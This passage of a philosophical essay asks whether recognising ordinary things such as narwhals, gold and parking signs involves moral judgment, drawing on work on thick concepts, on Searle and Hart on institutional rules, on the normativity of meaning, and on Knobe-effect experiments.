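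Väyrynen's reply also rules out one argument for the content reading, because a category can be hard to define without an unspoken value holding it together. Nobody can neatly define *narwhal* by the animal's appearance, since even the tusk is missing in most females. *Horse* is just as hard to define, and that difficulty has nothing to do with what anyone thinks of horses.

McDowell might welcome all this. He thought that even continuing a number series correctly depends on inclinations people acquire when they learn the rule, so understanding almost any concept requires immersion in a practice. But then the need for immersion doesn't distinguish *cruel* from arithmetic, so it can't be a sign of moral content.

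Väyrynen's examples seem to show more about defining words than about learning to apply them. A child who can't define *horse* can still recognise a new horse after seeing a few, whereas McDowell's outsider supposedly can't learn to recognise new cases of cruelty this way. *Painful* is a better comparison, because a creature that had never felt pain might well fail to pick out new cases. Applying *cruel* may similarly require some understanding of suffering and of what people intend. Whether it also requires an understanding of value is, as Väyrynen puts it, a further issue, and settling it requires other evidence.

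### In the meaning or in the use

Some of that evidence comes from sentences that sound contradictory, such as "Teasing him was cruel, and not bad in any way." The simplest explanation is that badness is part of what the word *cruel* means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most widely accepted view.

A thick word like *chaste* seems to convey approval even in sentences that don't assert it of anyone. "Isolde is chaste" normally conveys that her sexual restraint is good. "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan" don't imply that she is chaste. If the approval were simply part of what speakers assert when they call her chaste, it should be missing from these sentences too. But people who see nothing good in sexual restraint are reluctant to use any of them. The approval behaves more like a presupposition, which survives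 negation, just as somebody who says "I don't regret joining the party" still conveys that he joined.

Speakers can also sometimes suspend the evaluation. In an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, someone who enjoyed a carnival is sorry that it wasn't lewd and hopes that next year's will be. She doesn't seem to be misusing "lewd", and she isn't condemning next year's carnival.

Brent Kyle has defended the view that evaluation is part of the meaning of words like "chaste". Just as "not happy" usually suggests "unhappy", "not chaste" suggests "unchaste", and someone who rejects the idea of chastity won't want to call anyone unchaste. The question and the conditional imply that Isolde might be chaste, and someone who thinks restraint is never good in itself will think that nobody is. This accounts for the reluctance to use these sentences, but it takes two explanations, and a single one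 would be simpler.

Väyrynen locates the evaluation in how people use these words rather than in their meaning. Everyone knows that people who say *cruel* or *chaste* mostly accept the evaluation that goes with the word, so speakers take it for granted while they talk about something else. It becomes the topic only when someone objects. He thinks such facts may also explain why evaluation is more closely tied to these words than to *athletic* or *chocolatey*, which people often use as praise. Väyrynen also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on thick concepts, revised in January 2025, where he presents his own view sympathetically but concedes that not everybody shares the intuitions about sentences like the one about the carnival.

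The philosophers Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter studied the question experimentally, using a test that goes back to Paul Grice. Speakers can take back what they only suggest, but not what their words strictly mean. Someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" suggests that she isn't coming, but she can add "though I don't mean that I won't come." "He is a bachelor, though I don't mean that he is unmarried" is a contradiction. So if the condemnation in *rude* is only a suggestion, a speaker should be able to call a remark rude and then withdraw the condemnation.

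Willemsen and Reuter found in *Separability and the Effect of Valence* that speakers mostly could not cancel the evaluation in negative thick terms but could cancel it in positive ones. After three follow-up studies, they attributed the difference to social norms about evaluative language. Their 2021 paper, *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, reported that the evaluation in thick terms is only slightly easier to cancel than content that a sentence entails. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* that positive words have a second use, in which a speaker can call someone friendly and convincingly claim to be neutral.

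These results count heavily against the idea that *rude* merely suggests condemnation the way "I have to work" suggests that the speaker will be absent, but they don't show that the condemnation is part of the word's meaning. On Väyrynen's view, too, a speaker can't directly withdraw the evaluation and can only suspend it in roundabout ways that the experiments didn't test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the difference between positive and negative words may extend to *good* and *bad*. If so, how easily a speaker can cancel an evaluation is a poor measure of how much evaluation the word's meaning contains, since *good* is evaluative if any word is.

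### Trying the tests on narwhals, wombats and gold

"That's a narwhal, and it isn't good or bad in any way" sounds odd only because nobody had asked whether it was, and it doesn't sound like a contradiction. No group of speakers avoids asking "Is that a narwhal?" because they object to the values behind the word, and the speaker has no implied evaluation to cancel. *Narwhal* therefore fails both the tests that *cruel* passes and the tests that *chaste* passes, so placing the evaluation in a word's use instead of its meaning doesn't rescue the claim that every concept includes moral judgment.

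A word can have strong good or bad associations without evaluation being part of its meaning. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen searched collections of text for a way to identify evaluative adjectives. They found that *truly* and *really* often bring out the evaluative side of words like *courageous* and *awful*. They used this to separate such words from descriptive ones like *narrow* and from ones like *sunny*, which people merely associate with something good. Their method is for adjectives, so it can't classify *narwhal* directly, but a whale lover probably just associates the word with something good, as people do with *sunny*.

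*Gold* is a clearer example than *wombat*, because far more people have strong feelings about gold than about wombats. When King Midas sees his supper turn into gold, he despairs, but he applies the concept correctly. He can call the supper gold without scare quotes and without giving the word a special neutral sense.

Some nouns do contain a hidden standard. A person who makes sculptures for a living is an artist, but people may still say she is no artist because she doesn't do what an artist should. They may also call someone an artist because she meets that standard, even if she doesn't fit the ordinary description. Philosophers call *artist* a *dual character concept*, with a descriptive side and an evaluative side, either of which can apply without the other, though *artist* may instead be a word with two related meanings. It is a better model for the content reading than *cruel*, since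 it doesn't look like a moral word at first glance. But the model doesn't fit *narwhal*. "That's no narwhal" means that the thing is something else, such as a beluga or a piece of driftwood, and can't mean that a narwhal fails to meet a standard.

A broader definition of *evaluative* could cover many more concepts without supporting a claim about moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* describes a proposal by Kirchin on which a concept can be evaluative even when the person using it takes no positive or negative stance, so that even *contorted* and *similar* might count. If *similar* is evaluative, then much of recognition probably is too, since recognising a narwhal involves seeing that it is similar to other narwhals. But evaluation in this sense doesn't imply that anything is good or bad.

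The same supplement reports a stricter criterion from Roberts, on which a property is evaluative if it has an intrinsic link to human concerns, many different features can each bring it about, and none of those features guarantees it. Cruelty fits this well, but gold doesn't, because having 79 protons guarantees that an atom is gold. The criterion may still be too broad, since evolutionary fitness seems to meet it, but an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce isn't a merit in the relevant sense.

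Jonathan Dancy suggests that evaluative concepts can be told from others by whether their relevance to a decision needs explaining. Someone who changes her plans because there is water nearby must have a further reason, such as thirst, whereas no further reason is needed if she changes them because an act would be courageous. On this test *narwhal* belongs with *water*. Some philosophers object that courage gives a person reasons only if she cares about it, which would put *courageous* in the same group. That would be awkward for Dancy, but it would not make *narwhal* any more evaluative.

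### Putnam's entanglement

Thick concepts were only one part of Putnam's more ambitious argument. People use thick words to state facts, and even causes. For example, "People are starving because of the selfishness of others" is both an explanation and an accusation. According to Roberts, Putnam took McDowell's considerations to show that the evaluation and the explanation are too entangled for any analysis to separate. If Putnam is right, some factual claims are also evaluative.

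That still doesn't cover claims about wombats. To cover them, Putnam needed his other point, that every factual judgment relies on the values of coherence and simplicity.

A prospector finds yellow flakes in her pan. They are soft and heavy, and they flatten when she strikes them. She decides that they are gold because any other explanation would be more complicated. The flakes in the next pan are brittle, and she decides that they are pyrite. She relies on the same epistemic values, such as simplicity, in both judgments, so those values can't be what distinguishes the meaning of *gold* from the meaning of *pyrite*. She also relies on them when she decides that something is *not* gold.

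We can test whether these values are part of the meaning of *gold* in the same way as with *cruel*. "Those flakes are gold, but that isn't the simplest explanation of the evidence" is not a contradiction, because the simplest explanation is sometimes wrong. It would be strange for the prospector to say this, since she would be admitting that she believes something against her evidence. But the strangeness comes from her reasons for believing it, and a historian who knew what the flakes were could say the same thing about her case without sounding strange.

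Putnam's point about coherence and simplicity may well be true of all judgment, and his point about entanglement may be true of *cruel*, but together they don't establish the content reading. The values involved in every judgment are epistemic, and they aren't part of the meaning of ordinary kind words. Moral values plausibly are part of the meaning of some words, but only particular ones.

### Murdoch and the kestrel

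Murdoch's claim is harder to state precisely, because she was less interested in the meanings of words than in how people look at things. The idea behind McDowell's outsider is that someone might be unable to pick up a value concept without sharing its point of view. Roberts notes that Williams first heard this idea from Murdoch and Foot at a seminar in the 1950s. Murdoch extended it to perception. In her view, how people see a situation largely determines what they do in it, and seeing it accurately takes patience, honesty and some freedom from self-regard. Moral effort therefore goes on all the time, well before anyone makes a choice.

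Iris Murdoch describes looking out of a window, anxious and resentful over some injury to her prestige, and suddenly noticing a hovering kestrel. The brooding self disappears, and when she goes back to thinking about the injury, it seems less important. Something of moral importance has clearly happened in recognising an ordinary bird.

But the change came from Murdoch's attention to the bird, not from classifying it as a kestrel. A hawk she couldn't name might have had the same effect, and a warden who counts kestrels all day for a survey uses the same concept without improving his character. Murdoch could answer that the warden's dull, hurried looking is also a moral condition, though a poor one.

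A person's character can affect how they apply a word. A tourist who badly wants to tell his friends that he has seen a narwhal may think he sees a tusk on a beluga. Vanity has affected what he sees, and it takes a little honesty to look again. But he can only be wrong about the beluga if he means the same thing by *narwhal* as an honest observer does. His case supports the application reading, but it gives no reason to think that the meaning of *narwhal* includes a moral judgment of anyone.

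The example of the mother-in-law is more persuasive because of the words Murdoch gave her. *Vulgar* and *refreshingly simple* are thick terms, so replacing one with the other revises a judgment of the younger woman. Suppose instead that the mother-in-law had always thought her daughter-in-law was right-handed, looked again with the same new fairness, and saw that she was left-handed. She would have paid better attention, and perhaps she would deserve some credit for it, but she wouldn't have changed her opinion of her daughter-in-law.

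## Recognising a rule without endorsing it: the parking sign

The person on the boat could be the first human ever to see a narwhal, and the animal would still be a narwhal. Nobody could discover a parking sign in that way, because a painted plate on a post is a parking sign only if some people have a practice of permitting and forbidding others to park. Nobody can explain the concept without mentioning permission and prohibition, so it looks more likely than *narwhal* to have moral content.

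### Institutional facts

The philosopher John Searle calls facts that exist only within human institutions *institutional facts*. One example is the fact that a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he contrasts them with brute facts, such as the fact that there is snow near the summit of Everest.

Institutional facts depend on what people think, but they aren't matters of opinion. A pain exists only if somebody feels it, yet it can be a plain fact that a man has a pain in his back. Whether Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens, by contrast, depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging. Like pains, parking signs wouldn't exist without minds, but a driver who takes one for an advertisement is mistaken. Searle writes on his first page that such facts are not a matter of anyone's "preferences, evaluations, or moral attitudes".

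As a rough test of whether a feature is independent of observers, he suggests asking whether it could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. The test needs a small adjustment for narwhals, because they are probably sentient themselves but are narwhals whether or not anyone regards them as narwhals.

Searle's formula for the rules that create institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C". For a parking sign, X is a metal plate with certain markings, put up by the council's highways office. Y is a parking sign, which shows drivers when they may park there. C is the town's public streets under its current traffic law. The same plate on a student's bedroom wall doesn't restrict parking. As Smit and Buekens (2023) note, Searle thinks the recognition behind an institutional fact must be collective, so one driver can't turn a plate into a parking sign by deciding to treat it as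 one.

Searle calls rules like this *constitutive*, because they make possible something that wouldn't otherwise exist. The rules of chess are constitutive, since without them people would only be pushing bits of wood around a board. "No parking from 8 to 6" is a *regulative* rule, because it restricts something that anyone with a car could do without the rule.

### A forged sign and an outdated one

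Suppose a resident screws a copy of the plate to a post outside her house so that nobody takes her space. Drivers obey it for years. If everyone counts it as a parking sign, the formula seems to imply that it is one.

Barry Smith raised this problem about money in "The Construction of Social Reality" (Smith and Searle, 2003), an exchange with Searle that shares its title with Searle's book. He imagined a forger who floods Albania with fake dollar bills. People there count them as dollars, but an American bank would soon find that they aren't. Smith concluded that counting as something is different from being it.

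Searle replied that this difference also depends on what people count as what. A genuine dollar bill meets preferred criteria, which override what shopkeepers believe. For the sign, the main criterion is who put it up, so the resident's plate is a forgery even if it fools every driver in town. Searle added that he had meant the formula as a mnemonic, not a definition. Smith also asked what gives one context priority over another, since the answer seems to require a further context with the same problem. A complete theory of institutions would have to address this, but for one town's parking signs it is usually enough that the council, the police and the courts agree on who may put them up.

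Suppose the council repeals a parking restriction on Monday but doesn't remove the plate until Friday. On Wednesday anyone may park there. Whether the plate is still a parking sign depends on what "parking sign" means. If a parking sign has to express a rule that is in force, the plate stopped being one on Monday. If it only has to be something the council put up to tell drivers about a rule, the plate is still a parking sign, though outdated.

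The second answer seems closer to how people talk. Smith points out that the deeds to a house record the owner's right but are not the right itself. The plate likewise records a rule, and the rule can lapse before anyone removes the plate. Searle observes that a safety valve has the function of preventing explosions even if it is too badly made to prevent any.

Whether the rule is good doesn't affect whether the sign is genuine in any of these cases. The resident's plate is a forgery even if she put it up to keep a fire exit clear, and a petty reason for banning parking doesn't make the council's sign a fake.

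### Good signs and bad rules

Searle's account does give some help to a defender of the content reading, because he thinks functions always presuppose values. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks of it, but according to Searle, calling this its *function* relates that fact to values such as survival. If people valued glorifying God by making thumping noises above everything else, the noisier heart would be the better heart.

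Parking signs have a function too, so some are better than others. One hidden behind a tree is a bad parking sign. A stone can't be a bad stone unless somebody has a use for it, and narwhals are more like stones than signs in this respect. Searle says that humans have no function as such, and presumably narwhals don't either, although a narwhal's heart can malfunction.

The concept of a parking sign probably includes a standard for how well a sign informs drivers. A sign can meet that standard and still state an unjust rule, and a driver can recognise a sign without judging whether it meets the standard. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan have tried to define functions by their causal history, without appealing to anyone's values. Searle objects that Wright's definition would give colds the function of spreading germs. This dispute matters more for hearts than for parking signs, which people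 clearly make for a purpose.

### A visitor who thinks the rule unjust

A woman drives to an unfamiliar town to see her father in hospital. A sign on the street outside reserves every space for residents. She reads it correctly but thinks the rule is unjust because it leaves patients' families nowhere to park. She tells her passenger, "We can't park here."

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a distinction that fits her case. A person takes the *internal point of view* on a rule if they accept it as a standard of conduct. According to Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, such a person intends to follow the rule, criticises people who break it, regards that criticism as legitimate, and expresses it with words like "ought" and "wrong".

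Everyone else takes an external point of view, but they can differ greatly. Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" cares about the law only to avoid punishment. An anthropologist may describe how people understand their rules without accepting or rejecting those rules. Hart also described an "extreme" external observer, who records behaviour and ignores what anyone thinks about it.

The extreme observer might notice that cars seldom stop near plates of a certain design, and that slips of paper tend to appear on those that do. She could predict a good deal from this, but she wouldn't have the concept of a parking sign, because she wouldn't know that drivers consider themselves bound by a rule. The visitor does know this. Her concept is *about* a norm, but she can apply it without adopting the norm. Pomona College's *Hart’s Criticisms of Austin and the Realists*, a set of teaching notes, similarly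 distinguishes what the law requires of drivers at stop signs from their reasons for complying.

Even accepting a rule doesn't require moral approval. Hart thought people might accept a legal system out of self-interest, from habit, or because they want to do as others do. He allowed that some do so with a "more or less vivid realization that the rules are morally objectionable". A traffic warden who tickets cars outside a hospital and thinks the rule is heartless can still accept it in Hart's sense. Hart did think a legal system can't exist unless its officials accept its rules. So there would be no parking signs if nobody accepted any parking rules, but the person reading the sign need not accept them.

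The visitor's remark, "We can't park here", doesn't fit easily into either of Hart's categories. An internal statement expresses the speaker's acceptance of a rule, and she doesn't accept this one. An external statement would be something like "People in this town accept a rule against parking here", which isn't what she said. Joseph Raz called remarks like hers *detached statements*. The speaker states what people ought to do from the point of view of someone who accepts the rules, without sharing that point of view. An accountant does the same when she explains what her client must pay under a tax she opposes.

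Raz argued that Hart couldn't account for detached statements, and that acceptance in Hart's sense amounts to moral endorsement. *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability* (2007) defends Hart on both points. If Raz is right about acceptance, the warden morally endorses the rule by accepting it, contrary to what Hart supposed, but the visitor doesn't, since she doesn't accept it. She also doesn't need the scare quotes or special tone that people use to call a dance "lewd" without condemning it, because her passenger won't take her to approve of the rule anyway.

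Raz held that a law has authority if its existence gives people a reason to do what it requires and a reason to disregard conflicting considerations. According to Bix (2023), he also argued that we should understand legal officials' statements as moral claims. If he was right, the council makes a moral claim when it puts up a parking sign, and someone who doesn't realise this has missed something about the sign. But the visitor can recognise the claim and reject it, just as an atheist can recognise an altar.

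### Legal, conventional and moral norms

The visitor's "can't" refers to the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) distinguishes norms by their source, which may be morals, etiquette, prudence, the law, or the rules of a game. "You ought to move your car" could express a norm from almost any of these sources.

"You ought to move your car" expresses a legal norm if the council forbids parking there, and a prudential one if the speaker only means that moving the car would avoid a fine. If the car blocks a ramp that a neighbour needs for his wheelchair, the "ought" is moral, and it applies whether or not there is a sign.

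The "ought" could also be conventional. Perhaps everyone on the street leaves the space by the gate for an elderly man, though no law reserves it for him. On Hart's account, this is a rule rather than a habit because people would criticise a neighbour who took the space, and would think the criticism justified. If most people happen to park facing downhill, that is only a habit, and nobody minds an exception.

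Legal and moral norms often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. A driver who stays one minute too long on an empty street has broken the law but may not have wronged anyone. Concluding that she acted wrongly because she broke the law requires a further premise, that people have a general moral duty to obey the law. A person can reject that premise and still know perfectly well what a parking sign is.

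### Correct and incorrect use

A more general argument is that every concept, including *narwhal*, is normative because it can be applied correctly or incorrectly. A person who calls a beluga a narwhal has used the word incorrectly, and "incorrectly" sounds like a criticism. If using any concept means being subject to a norm, perhaps every concept involves value for that reason.

Much of the recent debate goes back to Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. In that case she should have answered 5. Her past answers can't refute him, because they fit both operations.

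One reply is that she meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that this only predicts what she will say, whereas what she means by "plus" determines what she *should* say. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If a sailor tends to call belugas "narwhals" in fog, we don't conclude that by "narwhal" he means "narwhal, or beluga in fog".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the best-known argument from correctness to an "ought" to a 1989 paper by Paul Boghossian. Applied to narwhals, it goes like this:

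1. If "narwhal" means narwhal, then it is correct to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is a narwhal.
2. So if "narwhal" means narwhal, speakers ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is a narwhal.

The conclusion is too demanding, because nobody could apply the word to every narwhal. Some philosophers therefore replace "ought to" with "may". But critics have a more basic objection to the step from 1 to 2. They accept 1 but say that "correct" there only sorts uses of the word into two groups, such as the true and the false. Nothing follows about what anyone should say unless we add that people ought to speak truly.

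Boghossian now agrees that correctness doesn't imply an "ought" of this kind. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he points out that someone who wants to mislead her audience ought to give a wrong answer to 68 + 57. He still counts correctness as normative in a weaker sense, because it involves measuring what people do against a standard. In the same sense, there are correct and incorrect ways to play a piece of music or fold a bike.

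Using a word incorrectly can even be morally better than using it correctly. A narwhal surfaces, and a poacher asks the woman on the boat what it is. She answers "a beluga" to protect it. Her lie works only because "beluga" keeps its ordinary meaning, so she has applied the word incorrectly, though she may well have done the right thing.

Allan Gibbard defends a stronger connection between meaning and norms in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012). Boghossian's earlier reply to him, *The Normativity of Content*, notes that Gibbard prefers to argue from rules rather than from correctness. Gibbard's weaker thesis is that claims about meaning imply claims about what people ought to do or believe, without any further normative assumption. His stronger thesis adds that a combination of normative and naturalistic concepts can fully define meaning.

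Gibbard gives the example that nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. He thinks this follows from what "nothing" means, and that such "oughts" make up the logic of the word. Boghossian replies that the norm may come from the nature of belief instead. People can also hope or wish for the same things they can believe, and different norms, if any, apply to those attitudes. Gibbard could answer that believing something just is accepting a sentence with a certain meaning, but infants and many animals seem to have beliefs without language.

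Boghossian's objection is a good one, but even if Gibbard's view survived it, that view wouldn't support the content reading. Gibbard uses a special "ought" that ignores all harmful consequences. Boghossian illustrates it with a demon who will blow up the world unless somebody believes both that snow is white and that nothing is white. In Gibbard's sense, that person still ought not to believe both. It is hard to see how a *moral* "ought" could ignore the destruction of the world.

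Gibbard's thesis is also about a single concept, meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his slogan that "the concept of meaning is normative, whereas the property of meaning is natural". On his view, "By 'narwhal' she means narwhals" is a normative claim, though a natural fact makes it true. "That is a narwhal" is a claim about an animal and doesn't attribute a meaning to any word.

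### If the town gave up its rules

The parking sign supports the selection reading more strongly than the narwhal does. What people care about helps to explain why they have a concept of narwhals, but not why narwhals exist. With parking signs, it helps to explain both. If everyone in the town, including its officials, stopped accepting traffic rules, the pieces of painted metal on its streets would soon no longer be parking signs.

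A historian could still work out which plates had once been parking signs. She would mean the same thing by "parking sign" as the drivers did, even if she thought their rules foolish or wicked. She would have to understand that they had treated some parking as forbidden, so the concept does have normative content in this sense. But the content reading requires a moral judgment of her own, and she wouldn't be making one.

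The application and response readings are about what happens when somebody applies the concept. It would take experiments to find out whether the visitor's anger at the rule would affect how she reads the sign.

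## Experiments on moral judgment and feeling in ordinary recognition

On the application reading, values affect when people judge that a concept applies. Psychologists can test this by changing only the moral side of a story and seeing whether people classify what happens in it differently. For some concepts they do, and the effect is large. But the best-known experiments are about actions and the people who perform them, so it takes care to work out what they imply for whales and signs.

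### The chairman and the environment

*Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) reports the best-known of these experiments. Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed. The second story is the same, but with "help" in place of "harm".

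The chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories. He knows what the program will do to the environment, but that is only a side effect of what he is trying to do, and he doesn't care about it. Yet 82% of the people who read the first story said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally.

Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking it. When the order moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he did that intentionally. Philosophers had disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Knobe's participants seemed to have no general answer, because their answer depended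 on whether they thought the side effect was good or bad.

These were small groups of people who happened to be in a park, but the result has held up well. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5% said he acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version. In comparisons the researchers describe as exploratory, the gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people with no migration background, and about 11 points larger among managers than among others. The version of the story affected people's answers far more than any personal characteristic the researchers recorded.

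### Deciding, desiring and opposing

The effect might have come from some peculiarity of the word "intentionally". Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, therefore looked for it in other words. They asked students how far they agreed with a statement about the person in a story, on a scale from 1 to 7, and collected results from other researchers. The average ratings were:

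| Statement about the person | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| had a desire to bring it about | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| decided to bring it about | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| advocated it | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| was in favour of it | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| was opposed to it | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The first two rows are about the chairman, and the figures for desire come from a study by Tannenbaum, Ditto and Pizarro. For "advocated" and "in favour of", the students read about an assistant manager at a chain of coffee shops who argues for a new procedure because it will increase profits. She dismisses its effect on the employees, who will have more work in one version and less in the other. For "opposed", they read about a chief executive who rejects a policy because it would reduce profits. He doesn't care about its effect on the environment, which it would harm in one version and help in the other.

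People didn't always agree with the statement even when the outcome was bad. For example, their average rating of whether the chairman had a desire to harm the environment was 3.4, slightly on the side of disagreement. Pettit and Knobe think the difference between the two versions matters more than which side of the midpoint an answer falls on. In an earlier study by Knobe, only 29% of participants said it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment, but none said it was his intention to help it.

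The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, as Pettit and Knobe had predicted. People were less willing to say that the executive opposed the bad outcome than that he opposed the good one. So the bad versions don't simply make people more willing to agree with whatever a researcher asks.

Another experiment involved no side effects. A man who doesn't know the code for a bomb presses keys at random, with a one in ten million chance of getting it right. When he hoped to save thousands of tourists by defusing the bomb, students were unsure whether he "intended" to defuse it, with an average rating of 3.8. When he hoped to kill them by detonating it, the average rating for "intended" was 5.6. The students agreed equally in both versions that he *wanted* to succeed. Pettit and Knobe admit that their theory doesn't predict this result.

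They conclude that moral judgment plays a part in applying every concept that "involves holding or displaying a positive attitude toward an outcome". That is a bold generalization from a handful of words, and each of their new experiments had between 37 and 62 participants. Still, the claim covers only one family of concepts, those people use to describe what someone is for or against.

### Coffee, beer and what might have happened

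Pettit and Knobe explain the effect with an analogy. Suppose someone hands out cups of coffee and beer, all at room temperature. People might well call the coffee cold and the beer warm, because they compare each drink with the temperature it ought to be. Similarly, people expect anyone to be at least slightly in favour of helping the environment and at least slightly against harming it. An indifferent chairman is therefore less in favour of helping than he should be, and more in favour of harming.

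For illustration, suppose that attitudes run from −10, completely against, to 10, completely for, and that an indifferent person is at 0. The expected attitude, which Pettit and Knobe call the default, is 2 for a good outcome and −2 for a bad one. If a person must be at least 2 points above the default to count as "in favour", the threshold is 4 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The indifferent person is then a borderline case when the outcome is bad, but 4 points short of being in favour when it is good. The real ratings fit this pattern. The average for the bad outcome was 3.8, close to the midpoint of 4, and the average for the good outcome was much lower.

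The theory also explains why moral judgment makes no difference in clear cases. If someone sets out to harm or help the environment, his attitude is far above either default, and people say he acts intentionally whatever they think of the result. If the chairman deeply regrets the harm but goes ahead anyway, people tend to say he caused it unintentionally, which makes sense if regret brings his attitude closer to the default.

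In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe extends this into a general account. He thinks people understand what happened by comparing it with what might have happened instead, and that they consider only a few of the possibilities. A person who sees a dented car compares it with the same car undented, not with the car levitating. Moral judgment helps determine which alternatives seem worth considering. When people hear that the chairman doesn't care about helping the environment, it occurs to them that he might have cared, but not that he might have gone out of his way to avoid helping.

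Knobe applies the same idea to judgments about causes. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The problem would not have happened if either of them had left the pen, but people's average agreement that each person caused it, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. On Knobe's account, people easily imagine the professor leaving the pen because that is what he should have done.

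Knobe ends the article by calling people "moralizing creatures through and through". In his view, moral judgment is part of how people apply these concepts from the start, not something that later distorts a neutral process. Of the experimental work on the subject, this comes closest to the claim that every act of recognition involves moral valuation.

It still supports the application reading better than the content reading. "Warm" means the same thing for beer and coffee, although a person's expectations about each drink affect when she uses the word. "In favour of" seems to work the same way. Knobe cites evidence that people who start out with different moral views about harming the environment reach different conclusions about whether the chairman harmed it intentionally. If "intentionally" meant something different to each of them, they wouldn't really be disagreeing about the chairman.

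A defender of the content reading could answer that the connection is closer than this suggests. A tourist whose vanity makes him see a tusk on a beluga has made a mistake, but if Knobe is right, people who judge the chairman by a moral default are applying the concept *intentional* in the normal way. Perhaps a concept that people can't apply without a moral standard has some moral content. That is reasonable for *intentional*, but the content reading is about every concept, so the argument would have to be made again for each of the others.

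### Blame, wording and norms

Other researchers accept the results but explain them differently. Some suggest that people want to blame the chairman, then look for reasons to do so, and call the harm intentional because that helps to justify the blame.

Knobe describes several findings that count against this. Liane Young and her colleagues gave the chairman's story to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who have very weak emotional reactions to things that upset most people. The patients showed the usual pattern, and all of them said the harm was intentional. In other experiments, breaking a rule led to something good, as it would if the missing pens had stopped the receptionist from stabbing someone in the eye. People still regarded the rule-breaker as more of a cause than the person who kept the rule. Giving him credit for a happy outcome would not seem to help anyone blame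 him.

The German study suggests another difficulty. Of the people who read about the harm, 110 said that the chairman did *not* cause it intentionally, but they still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. The average among those who called the harm intentional was 5.3. So people blame him more if they think he acted intentionally, but they can blame him without thinking so.

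In *Moral evaluation shapes linguistic reports of others' psychological states, not theory-of-mind judgments*, Cova, Dupoux and Jacob (2010) object that the evidence shows only that moral evaluation affects how people *report* what is in someone else's mind, not how they think about it.

People's answers often differ from what they think. Knobe gives the example of a bathroom that has been out of order for three years. Someone filling in a form that asks whether the building has a bathroom may tick "no", even though she knows the room exists, because she assumes the question is about usable bathrooms. Similarly, people might avoid saying that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment because it sounds like an excuse.

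Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski tested whether people call the harm intentional to avoid excusing the chairman. They let people answer that he didn't harm the environment intentionally but was responsible for it. That answer doesn't excuse him, but just as many people as before said that he acted intentionally. In another study, people with Asperger's syndrome, who tend to take questions literally, showed the same pattern as everyone else. People are also more likely to agree that the chairman "harmed the environment in order to increase profits" than that he "helped the environment in order to increase profits", even though denying the first statement wouldn't excuse him.

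These results make it unlikely that people are just being careful not to excuse the chairman. But they don't fully answer Cova and colleagues, because in all of these studies people expressed their judgments by choosing or rating words. The two sides may also be closer than they seem. On Knobe's account of "in favour", people place the chairman at the same point on the scale in both stories, and only the default they compare him with changes. They therefore classify the same attitude differently, but it isn't clear whether they think about him differently or only describe him differently.

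The most important objection for the application reading is that the effect may not be specifically moral. *Questioning the influence of moral judgment* (2010), a commentary on Knobe's article, attributes his results to norm violations in general. In *Reversing the side-effect effect*, Uttich and Lombrozo explain why norms might matter even to someone who reasons like a scientist. People learn more about a person's mind from behaviour that breaks a norm than from behaviour that conforms to one. If a dinner guest drinks her soup from the bowl, she probably wanted to, but nobody learns much about her if she uses a spoon. Similarly, the chairman reveals more about himself by going ahead with a harmful program than with a helpful one. On this view, moral norms matter because they are norms, and rules of etiquette would have the same effect.

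The story about the pens fits this explanation better than it fits Knobe's slogan. Other researchers changed the story so that professors always take pens and assistants never do, and people still picked out the professor, so they were not just picking out whoever did something unusual. But a department's rule about pens is more like a parking restriction than a moral rule. Knobe notes that people's judgments about intentional action also depend on conventional rules and on the agent's own interests.

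Moral norms seem to be among the norms that affect judgments about causes. Knobe reports that people who oppose abortion are more likely than those who support abortion rights to see a woman's seeking an abortion as the cause of what happens afterwards. Nanay, in *Neither moralists, nor scientists*, thinks that Knobe offers a false choice and that people are simply very sensitive to what could have happened. If so, moral judgment is one of several things that direct their attention to one possibility over another.

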